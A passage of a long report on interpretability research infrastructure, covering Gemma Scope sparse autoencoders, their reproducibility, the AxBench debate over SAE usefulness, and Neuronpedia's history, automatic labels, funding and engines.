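DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention step, which moves information between words; the output of the MLP, which processes each word's activations separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, kept these three sites and extended the work to the whole Gemma 3 family (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, 2025). The parameter and storage totals for the second release come from Google DeepMind's announcement post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

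| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of the 27-billion model | All ten Gemma 3 models: 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version |
| Features per SAE, every layer | 16,000 and 65,000 (2B); 16,000 and 131,000 (9B) | 16,000 and 262,000 |
| Features per SAE, selected layers | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million |
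| Active features (L0) | Several levels for each SAE | Targets of 10 and 100; on four layers per model, 10, 50 and 150 |
| Other tools | One set of transcoders for the 2B model | Transcoders for every layer, crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes |
| Activations stored during training | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

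A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict a component's output from its input, so that researchers can trace a computation from layer to layer. A crosscoder is an SAE for several layers at once, which helps when a feature spans more than one layer. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers of each model.

The first release contains more than 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity level separately. Producing it took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. That is about three times the compute used to train the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, by the usual estimate that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

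The storage figures are so large because an SAE trains on activations, which take up much more space than text. In Gemma 2 9B, a single word's activations at one site of the residual stream are 3,584 numbers. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion words take about 115 terabytes, and DeepMind needed them for every site in every layer. It kept them on disk because, by its own calculation, storing them for up to a hundred days was usually at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. A finished SAE with 131,000 features takes only about 3.8 gigabytes, so a university can easily store one even though it could not have trained it.

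Gemma Scope 2 also addressed some known faults. One is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words that start with L might be inactive on "lion" because a separate lion feature covers that word. DeepMind reduced this problem with a training method called Matryoshka. It also changed how it trained the SAEs for chat models. In 2024, it trained them on ordinary text formatted as user messages. For the new release, it started with copies of the base models' SAEs and trained them further on real replies from Gemma, so researchers can compare each chat SAE directly with its base counterpart.

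Gemma Scope includes so many SAEs that two teams could easily study the same behaviour in different ones and get results that are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most people default to a residual-stream SAE with 262,000 features, about 30 to 60 of them active at a time. If small teams follow that advice, their findings will at least refer to the same files.

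### Why nobody can retrain a lost SAE

A Gemma Scope SAE file is easy to copy but practically impossible to recreate. The training text came from the same mixture as Gemma 1's training data, which Google has not published. The order of the data can't be recovered either, because DeepMind's training jobs shared a stream of activations but ran at different speeds. Lieberum and colleagues mention that the jobs did not all receive the same data in the same order.

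A new SAE would have different features even if it were trained on identical data in identical order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this at EleutherAI in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

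The two SAEs' features can't be matched by number, because their order is arbitrary. In the small example above, swapping features 1 and 3 throughout would leave the SAE's reconstructions unchanged. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that matches the features of the two SAEs one to one so that the average similarity between pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

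Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The cutoff of 0.7 is a judgement call, but a slightly different one would probably not change these figures much, because most pairs were either very similar or hardly similar at all. The team then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

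The unmatched features were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description accurately predicted where it would be active. The closest feature in the second SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who had published a finding about the first feature and then lost the file containing its SAE could not have recovered the feature from the second SAE.

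These percentages may not apply exactly to Gemma Scope, because Paulo and Belrose tested three types of SAE but not JumpReLU, the type Gemma Scope uses. One older type was considerably more stable, and in earlier work on GPT-2, smaller SAEs of that type shared more than 90% of their features. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew, and Gemma Scope's SAEs are large. Several sets in Gemma Scope 2 include SAEs trained with extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity, so anyone can now measure the overlap directly.

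The experiment also cast doubt on a finding by Balagansky and colleagues, who had used the same pairing algorithm to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and found that many of them corresponded. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind, in personal communication, that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. They think the matches probably depended on the shared seed. This undocumented choice could affect any study that compares SAEs from the collection.

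Once an SAE is lost, the number 12,082 no longer identifies a feature. Only the paper's description of the feature, its example texts and its reported effects remain. Other researchers can use those to search another SAE for a similar feature, but they may not find one and couldn't confirm that it was the same one.

A team worried about this could save the single feature along with the paper. A JumpReLU feature can be computed without the rest of the SAE, since it needs only its own encoder weights, bias, threshold and decoder direction. For Gemma 2 9B, that is 7,170 numbers, or about 29 kilobytes. This doesn't work for TopK SAEs, another common type, because whether a feature is active depends on whether it ranks among the strongest. The saved feature would keep the paper's central claim testable for as long as the model is available, but someone with only that feature couldn't look for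 others that explain the data better.

### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3

Even when all the files survive, researchers move on to newer models. According to the Gemma Scope 2 announcement, ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, will switch its exercises from the 2024 SAEs to the new ones. Students who learn on Gemma 3 will naturally do their first projects on it and have less reason to open a Gemma 2 SAE.

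A finding about a Gemma 2 feature doesn't carry over to Gemma 3, because the models have different weights and the feature's number and direction have no meaning in the new one. Gemma 3 also has no 2-billion or 9-billion-parameter version. The only size in both families is 27 billion, and the first Gemma Scope release covers just three layers of that model.

To extend the hypothetical deception finding, an outside researcher would have to run the original prompts through Gemma 3 and search for features that separate the lies from the truths. Finding one with the same effect on lying would be good evidence that the result isn't specific to Gemma 2. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because the new model might represent deception differently, or the new SAE might have missed the feature, since DeepMind changed the training method between the two releases. The prompts and labels can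 be used with any model, so they are more valuable in the long run than the feature number, although a hurried team may be more likely to lose them.

The older SAEs are still available. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page mainly covered the Gemma 3 tools but directed researchers working with Gemma 2 to the original release.

### Loading the files with SAELens

Many researchers open these SAEs with SAELens, a free Python library that downloads an SAE by name and attaches it to the right place in the model. Hugging Face's page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* includes sample SAELens code. The code leaves the release and SAE names blank and refers the reader to a list on GitHub, under the personal account of Joseph Bloom, who trained some of the earliest public SAEs. Using DeepMind's SAEs therefore depends partly on somebody keeping a small project up to date.

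The SAELens library also changes. Version 6 reorganised it, and scripts written for earlier versions may need changes. The sample code unpacks three items from the loading command, which are the SAE, its settings and data on sparsity. If a new version of the command returned only the SAE, a script written for three items would stop at its first step, even with the weights intact. The simplest remedy is to install the version the original researchers used, if they recorded it.

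This is a milder problem than a lost file. An SAE consists of two tables of weights, two lists of biases and a list of thresholds, and a competent programmer or an AI agent could write a new loader in an afternoon. DeepMind made this easier by building its rescaling of the activations into the final weights, so users can feed in activations as they are. But the activations must come from exactly the right place in the model. The attention SAEs, for example, take activations from before the last transformation in the attention step.

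### Are SAEs worth preserving?

Some researchers doubt that SAEs are useful enough to justify the effort. The best-known evidence is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that a mostly Stanford team built on Gemma Scope. It covers two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each layer, the team took 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia, the website where people browse these features.

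One of its tests is steering, in which a method must make the model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, follows the request and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Averaged over the four layers, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 and SAE features scored 0.165. Difference-in-means also beat SAE features, at 0.239. It takes the average activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds the result to the model's activations.

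The other test is detecting whether a text contains the concept. Difference-in-means scored 0.942 and SAEs scored 0.695, where guessing would score 0.5. But when the team chose the feature using its labelled examples instead of the Neuronpedia label, the SAE score rose to 0.917, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong feature. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the concepts can't have been very subtle. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly to 0.157.

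DeepMind's own interpretability team then reached a similar conclusion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They had expected SAEs to do well because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

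A linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations, was almost perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a combination of about twenty fit it but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE was apparently discarding information that the task needed.

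Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They were more concerned that other teams were finding the same thing, and that there were so few convincing cases of SAEs beating a simpler method. They decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring behaviour that nobody can explain. The SAEs had quickly exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, although the team thought it could plausibly have found these in other ways given more time. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after this decision, in the hope that others would find it useful.

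Outside teams have replied to AxBench, also using SAEs from Gemma Scope. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that people choose steering features in the wrong way, because labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, which may have little to do with its effect on the output. In one example, a feature responds strongly to the word "primary", but when they turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model only repeated "school". Another feature made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, though it scored zero on their measure of how well a feature's effect matches the words that activate it.

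They address this with a quick test, turning each feature up once on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words associated with it become more likely. They discard the features that fail. The table shows steering scores for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
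| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no features discarded | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest test | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The improvement is large, but choosing better features explains only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain was present before Arad and colleagues discarded any features, so that portion must come from other differences in how they ran the experiment. The last row also seems to average over only the concepts whose features passed the test, while the competing methods were tested on all 500. The result therefore shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that SAEs can steer towards any concept.

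In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, focused on the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They worked with two other layers of the 9-billion-parameter model and with sparser SAEs than AxBench had used. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and relabeled them with that tag. They also used Arad and colleagues' test to remove features with little effect on the output. Steering with the remaining features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several of the sites, but remained below prompting.

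As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under the features' existing Neuronpedia labels and got results similar to those of Wu and colleagues. So the original low scores were apparently not specific to the layers AxBench used. The comparison with LoRA is more doubtful, because they took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting also improved with their simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too.

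How to choose features for steering is still an open question. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the common practice of taking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to do it.

The evidence supports a fairly narrow criticism of SAEs. Someone who already knows which concept they want to detect or steer, and has labelled examples, should normally start with a prompt or a linear probe. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and neither benchmark tests that. The criticism is also a stronger reason not to spend heavily again on new SAEs than to discard the old ones, which cost little to store. Published findings refer to these files whether or not the method has a future. The dispute over AxBench could only make progress because three teams could download SAEs from the same collection,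 and the third could rerun the first team's test with the second team's measure. If DeepMind had withdrawn the weights when it lost interest, the original negative result would have been as hard to check as the positive ones.

### Gemma 4 and the other SAE collections

DeepMind doesn't appear to have released a Gemma Scope for Gemma 4. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page described tools for Gemma 3, and in August Google's developer page mentioned only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Neuronpedia listed a set of Gemma 4 SAEs in October 2026, but credited them to David Chanin, a researcher whose earlier work helped to identify feature absorption. It also credited him with SAEs for Qwen 3.5, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3, and another collection of Matryoshka SAEs. It is encouraging that an individual can now supply SAEs for new models. But people who build on them are relying on someone who may change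 jobs, a problem that a large laboratory's release was supposed to avoid.

Other organisations have also published SAEs. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a later version covers a reasoning model that DeepSeek derived from that model. Alibaba has released Qwen Scope for its own models. OpenAI has trained SAEs on GPT-4, but its entry in Neuronpedia's list is for GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offers an SAE for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which is much larger than any Gemma model. The model's size makes this SAE attractive for studying complex behaviour, but following a computation through the layers requires an SAE or a transcoder at each layer. Gemma Scope 2 provides these, trained by the same method, for five model sizes, so it is the better choice for testing whether a finding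 depends on size.

### What a stranger needs to rerun a Gemma Scope finding

The Gemma models and the SAEs are both on Hugging Face, under different terms. The SAEs' licence lets anyone copy and republish them with credit, so a university could legally keep its own copy in case Google removed them. The Gemma 2 models have a custom Google licence, and anyone who wanted to keep a working set of both models and SAEs would first have to check its terms.

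It isn't always obvious which model a finding is about. The 2024 release had no SAEs for the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, so Wu and colleagues applied the base model's SAEs to it, as was common practice. SAEs often transfer reasonably well between the two versions. But someone who assumed that the SAE and the model matched exactly, and so loaded the base model, would get different numbers.

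Code and computing are the easier conditions to meet. DeepMind provides a tutorial notebook, and the sample code for SAELens is short. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on a consumer graphics card, and their whole experiment ran within 24 hours on a single machine with H100 chips for most of the Stack Exchange sites. Two people could not have trained a set of SAEs comparable to Gemma Scope themselves.

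DeepMind documented its side well, apart from the shared seed. Its papers give the learning rate, batch size, number of training tokens and starting weights. Documentation is weaker in later papers that use the SAEs. A paper that reports on "feature 12,082 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B" has not identified a specific feature, because the 2024 release has SAEs for the base model at that layer in eleven combinations of site and width, each at several levels of sparsity, and every one has a feature 12,082.

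## Neuronpedia: a public platform for browsing and testing features

An SAE file contains tables of numbers and no explanation of what any feature means. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher has to download the model and the SAE, run a few million words through both, and read the passages on which the feature was most active. Neuronpedia does this for every feature in an SAE and publishes the results. Anyone with a web browser can look up a feature, test it on their own text and share a link to it.

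### From a labelling game to a research platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the first version of Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, the individual units inside the model's MLPs. He used data and code from OpenAI, where a team had asked GPT-4 to explain each neuron. He added data from Neuroscope, a website where the researcher Neel Nanda had published the texts that activate each neuron most strongly.

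GPT-4's explanations were often poor, so Lin turned the site into a game in which players wrote their own explanations and a language model scored them. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game helped with only a small part of one research question. In early 2024, Lin closed the game and rebuilt the site for people who work with SAEs.

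Joseph Bloom, who had just published SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, helped set the new direction. Lin had put more than 3,000 of Bloom's features per layer on the site before telling him, and wrote "I hope you don't mind". The remaining features followed, bringing the total to about 295,000 dashboards. Other people could now search and test Bloom's features without him having to build a website.

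Lin released Neuronpedia's code on 31 March 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it. The release also included more than 4 terabytes of data on 11 models. By October 2026, Neuronpedia had more than 5 terabytes of data and listed 40 models.

Neuroscope has not grown in the same way. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes it as a working website that has not been updated for newer models. It is less clear whether OpenAI's 2023 explanations are still online at their original address, since *GLUScope* discusses only a later OpenAI viewer. Neuronpedia imported data from both sources, which gives that data some protection if the originals disappear.

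Those early neuron explanations seemed obsolete for a while, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and SAEs promised units with clearer meanings. Then in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Part of the difference comes from a change in definition, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 2023 figure directly with Cammarata's estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model.

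Neuronpedia returned to neurons a few weeks later. A post dated 9 November 2026, listed in its *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million explanations from the community. Whether or not Cammarata turns out to be right, researchers had gone back to a kind of data that the field had mostly abandoned two years earlier, so deleting it would have been a mistake.

### One feature, from dashboard to export

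Feature 12,530 of one of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs is a simple example. The SAE reads the residual stream after the first of the model's twelve layers. On the feature's dashboard, Neuronpedia shows two automatic labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "terms related to APIs, such as API calls, API tokens, and API versions", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to APIs". (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.)

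The dashboard also lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. "API" and "api" come first, with scores of 1.08 and 1.07, and "HTTP" and "proxy" are further down. But the list also contains "oca" and "istry", which have no obvious connection with APIs. Neuronpedia calculates these scores by comparing the feature's direction with each token's direction. This ignores the eleven later layers, so for a feature this early in the model, the list is only a rough guide to its effect on the output.

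The feature is active on 0.006% of tokens. The dashboard uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, so at that rate the prompts would contain about 190 examples. A feature ten times rarer would have fewer than twenty. The prompts come from ordinary web pages, which could be a problem for the two fellows in the invented case. Such text might contain hardly any examples of a chatbot contradicting what it just said, in which case the dashboard for a feature that tracks this would show whatever else activated it.

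Visitors can make up for this with the live test. They type in a sentence, Neuronpedia's servers run the model and the SAE on it, and the page shows how active the feature is on each word. If the fellows' feature were on the site, an outsider could spend a few minutes testing it and get a first idea of whether it tracks role-play instead of deception. A few sentences can't settle the question, but the results might show that a full rerun isn't worth the time.

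Visitors can also steer the model with the feature, choosing the strength, the amount of randomness and the random seed. Steering can reveal features like the one that responded to "primary" but made the model write "school".

Each dashboard has a permanent link. The link for this feature ends in "gpt2-small/1-res-jb/12530", which gives the model, the SAE and the feature number. The page also names the exact weights file on Hugging Face. Each SAE on the site has its own name, so citing the link avoids the ambiguity of a reference like "feature 12,082 in layer 20".

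Researchers can also download the data behind a dashboard, either one feature at a time through Neuronpedia's API or in bulk. At first the bulk files covered only some SAEs, and Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* directed people to request others by email. By November 2025, exports of all the site's data, including dashboards and labels, were publicly available, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

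### How reliable the automatic labels are

Nobody could label tens of millions of features by hand, so Neuronpedia has language models do it. In the oldest method, a language model receives texts that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation on each token, and describes the pattern in a phrase. This method produced both labels for feature 12,530. A second step can score the phrase by having another model predict how active the feature will be on each token of a text, using only the phrase and the text. The score is higher when the predictions are closer to the real activations.

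This score is based mostly on texts that activate the feature strongly, so a label can score well even if the feature also responds weakly to many other things. Scoring cost about 24 cents per label in 2023, and at that price, scoring the 50 million labels in the 2025 release would have cost $12 million. Many labels may have no score. In September 2026, Neuronpedia still showed "No Scores" beside the label "terms related to qualifiers and classifications", which describes a feature from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A reader cannot tell from the page whether such a vague label is accurate.

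A better measure is the AxBench detection test, where features chosen by their Neuronpedia labels scored 0.695, less than halfway from guessing to a perfect score. Searching the labels for "deception" and taking the first result is therefore a poor way to find a deception feature. The score doesn't imply that half the labels are wrong, because a label can describe its feature correctly while another feature, with a less obvious label, detects the concept better.

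Newer labels should be somewhat better. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a method introduced in June 2025 also shows the language model the ten tokens the feature promotes most, so the label can reflect what the feature does as well as what activates it. Neuronpedia's labelling server uses software from EleutherAI, whose paper *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five new ways of scoring labels.

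In November 2025, Neuronpedia relabelled many Gemma Scope features using newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new labels cover layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter chat model, where Wu and colleagues ran some of their AxBench tests. Their figures may therefore be too pessimistic for today's labels, but the announcement included no scores showing how much the labels had improved. Someone who repeats the experiment now could also choose different features while following the same instructions. Dashboards can display several labels for a feature, each with the method and model that produced it, so authors can specify which label they used.

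Some neurons are hard to label even with a very good language model, because the strongest examples don't show what the neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze found one in the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Like most recent models, OLMo computes each neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers:

activation = Swish(x_gate) × x_in

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive inputs or from two negative ones, but two negative inputs usually give a much smaller result.

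The neuron's weights suggested that it was related to the word "again". Its strongest positive activations occurred when both inputs were positive and had no obvious pattern. The examples in which both inputs were negative, 17.34% of the total, had a clear one. In these, the neuron was active where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once", and made the model more likely to write it. A dashboard of only the strongest activations would not have shown this pattern, and a language model labelling the neuron from that dashboard would have had no useful evidence. This limitation matters more now that Neuronpedia has added millions of neurons.

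### Whose results Neuronpedia hosts

In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases, nine of them featured at the top of the page. A release is usually a set of SAEs, but it can also be a benchmark or an interactive demonstration of a method.

| Origin | Releases | Featured | For GPT-2 Small or Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire) | 9 | 5 | 1 |
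| Anthropic's fellowship programme | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| University groups | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other research organisations | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Named individuals | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| No author shown | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Individuals account for 14 releases, more than any other group. Half of these come from two people who have worked closely with Neuronpedia, David Chanin (five) and Joseph Bloom (two). Chanin develops SAELens, which belongs to the same organisation as Neuronpedia, Decode Research. Getting a set of SAEs onto the site may be harder for someone without such a connection than the total suggests.

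Companies and Anthropic's fellows supplied seven of the nine featured releases. New methods from a large laboratory can also spread across the site quickly. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model is representing at each word, arrived in July 2026, and Neuronpedia extended it to ten more models in less than a week.

Ten of the 40 models came out in 2026, nineteen in 2025 and nine in 2024. The other two are Pythia-70M, from 2023, and GPT-2 Small, from 2019. Neuronpedia still hosts seven releases for these two models, and only one of the seven comes from a company. So it has kept small-team work online, including the SAEs that Lin uploaded for Bloom at the beginning of 2024, after most researchers moved on to newer models.

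The list can't show how many results Neuronpedia has turned down or removed, or how many teams never asked. A feature's dashboard may also stay online after live testing ends, because live testing needs a separate server for each model. In November 2025, Neuronpedia added a page listing the models and SAEs currently available for live use. Anyone planning work around an old feature should check that page first.

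### Money, and the dependence on one founder

Neuronpedia was first funded by short-term grants and Lin's savings. One early grant was $2,500 from the funding platform Manifund, where Austin Chen estimated that the first three or four weeks of work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. By 9 February 2024 the grants had run out, and Lin was paying its bills himself.

In his application for Neuronpedia at the time, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin asked for $250,000 for one year. About $90,000 was for taxes, $36,000 to $60,000 was for servers and databases, and most of the rest was for his living costs and some hired help. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, bug fixing and fundraising. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI safety, then paid for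 a year.

The list of supporters has since grown, and in October 2026 it included Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. Neuronpedia doesn't list amounts or end dates, so a researcher deciding whether to rely on the site can't tell whether it has money for three months or three years. Public donations don't seem to matter much. The donation page, Neuronpedia's *Decode*, showed one donor, David Chanin.

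Anthropic partly funds Neuronpedia and, with its fellows, supplies five of the nine featured releases. Its methods attract a lot of interest anyway, so this isn't evidence that it bought that prominence. But a platform with few funders has an obvious incentive to serve them before a two-person team, which has nothing comparable to offer.

Staff time has been a bigger constraint than servers. Lin wrote in 2025 that research collaborations "don't scale well because they're bottlenecked on our engineering resources". Each new kind of SAE or experiment required changes to the site, and somebody had to check them with the researchers. Lin released the code partly so that researchers could do some of this work themselves.

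Even Google DeepMind had to wait for Neuronpedia to finish adding Gemma Scope 2. DeepMind released the weights in December 2025. On 28 January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the dashboards and labels for some models were unfinished, and that they expected to complete them by 14 February. They promised an announcement in the next post, which came out on 21 April. By October, Neuronpedia listed all ten Gemma 3 models. The work covered more than 64 million features. A delay of a few months does little harm to a large laboratory, but it could use up most of a six-month fellowship.

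Lin no longer does everything alone. Chanin looks after SAELens, Michael Hanna maintains the software that draws attribution graphs, and volunteers contribute to both projects. But the main code repository is still under Lin's personal GitHub account, and anyone who wants to add data to the shared collection has to email him.

### Whether someone else could continue it

A successor would have most of what it needs. The code and data are under the MIT licence, and Lin designed the website, database, model servers and labelling service to run separately, so someone could keep the website and replace the software that runs the models. According to the instructions, which Ecosyste.ms copied in April 2026, a user can start a local copy on an ordinary computer with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and import whichever SAEs they need.

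A local copy starts with an empty database and supports live tests on only one model at a time. Searching the labels by meaning requires a paid OpenAI account. The instructions for adding new SAEs and for labelling features in bulk were still marked "under construction" a year after Lin named poor documentation as the biggest risk of the open-source release.

Preserving the data without the live tests would be cheap. At Amazon's usual price of about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 5 terabytes costs roughly $115 a month, plus charges for downloads. A university library could afford that. Running dozens of models for anyone who wants to test a feature costs far more, and a successor with little money would probably have to drop most of the models.

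The permanent links are harder to replace. A new host could keep the last part of each link, which identifies the feature, but the first part is Neuronpedia's web address. Unless Lin or Decode Research transferred that address, all Neuronpedia links in published papers would stop working. The public exports contain activations, labels and related data, but may not include users' lists and comments.

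Ecosyste.ms counted 98 copies of Neuronpedia's code repository on GitHub in April 2026. Making a copy takes one click, so people probably made most of them out of curiosity or to suggest a change. There is no sign that another team maintains a second public Neuronpedia. Companies and universities may run private ones, but nobody has yet shown that an outside group could take over the whole service.

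### New engines and old numbers

Neuronpedia also depends on an engine, the software that runs a model and lets researchers read or change its activations. Neuronpedia originally used TransformerLens, a library by Nanda and Bloom. In January 2026 it was using NNsight, from the National Deep Inference Fabric, for several newer models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. By the end of August it had moved all its production work to its own engine, interp-engine.

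*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard places where a researcher can read a model's activations, with the same names for every model. Lin reports that for DeepSeek V4 Flash, interp-engine processes more than 40 times as much text per second as Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library. In a side-by-side demonstration with the same model, interp-engine took about one-seventh as long. The extra speed lets Neuronpedia host larger models and allow each user more requests.

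Neuronpedia checked the new engine by comparing the engine's results for more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines. The comparison exposed several incorrect outputs in other engines, which Neuronpedia helped to fix. Lin doesn't name those engines or describe the errors in the announcement, so it is hard to know whether any published results are affected. The comparison scripts are public, so anyone can rerun them, but they can't detect a mistake that all the engines share.

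Changing the engine doesn't affect the example texts and labels stored in a dashboard, such as those for feature 12,530, unless Neuronpedia generates them again. The live test computes new numbers each time, so its results can change. Two correct engines can round differently, and a threshold can magnify the difference. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 5.5. If one engine calculates its provisional score as 5.501 and another as 5.499, the first outputs an activation of 5.501 and the second outputs zero. Steering is even more sensitive, because one changed word can alter everything the model writes after it, even with the same seed.

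Engines can also prepare a model differently. TransformerLens normally shifts GPT-2's residual-stream activations so that they average zero at each token. This doesn't change the model's output, but an SAE trained on the shifted activations gives different results on unshifted ones. A new engine has to apply the same shift for these older SAEs, or the live test results won't match the dashboard on the same page.

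The dashboard for feature 12,530 lists the weights file, the source of the text and the number format, but not the engine or its version. If a 2025 paper reports an activation of 7.2 from a live test and a reader now gets 6.8, the reader can't find out why from the page. An author can prevent most of this problem by downloading the feature's data when the paper comes out and recording the date, the engine and the exact test sentences.

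### What Neuronpedia provides on the five conditions

Neuronpedia is most useful to people without compute. A student with a laptop can test a feature of a 70-billion-parameter model, which would otherwise need several expensive graphics cards. The API was still available in November 2026. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* then offered every tool on the site "from code" as well as in the browser, although the blog's menu no longer linked to the API. Some functions require a free key. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, it limited each batch request to four prompts of at most 256 tokens. An experiment with 500 short prompts would have taken 125 requests, which is tedious but possible. The long conversations that a study of deception might need would have exceeded the token limit.

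The link and the weights file named on the dashboard are a better record of which model and SAE were used than many papers provide. Neuronpedia doesn't replace the weights files, though, because its exports contain what the features did on a sample of text, and nobody can reconstruct an SAE from that.

The platform also makes the code condition less important for simple checks, because a stranger can test or steer a feature without installing anything. Rerunning a whole study still requires its scripts, prompts and labels, which a feature's dashboard doesn't include. The two fellows could have put their SAE on Neuronpedia, cited the right link and left a comment describing the feature as a deception detector. A stranger would know which feature the fellows meant, but not which questions they had asked the model or which answers they had counted as lies.

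## The National Deep Inference Fabric: remote access to large models

Neuronpedia lets people test features on the models it hosts, but rerunning a whole study on a 70-billion-parameter model requires access to all of the model's activations and a machine that can hold it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run by a team at Northeastern University in Boston, provides both. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on a supercomputer, and researchers send it experiments over the internet. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) The team also develops NNsight, the free Python library researchers use to write those experiments.

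### Why so much research uses small models

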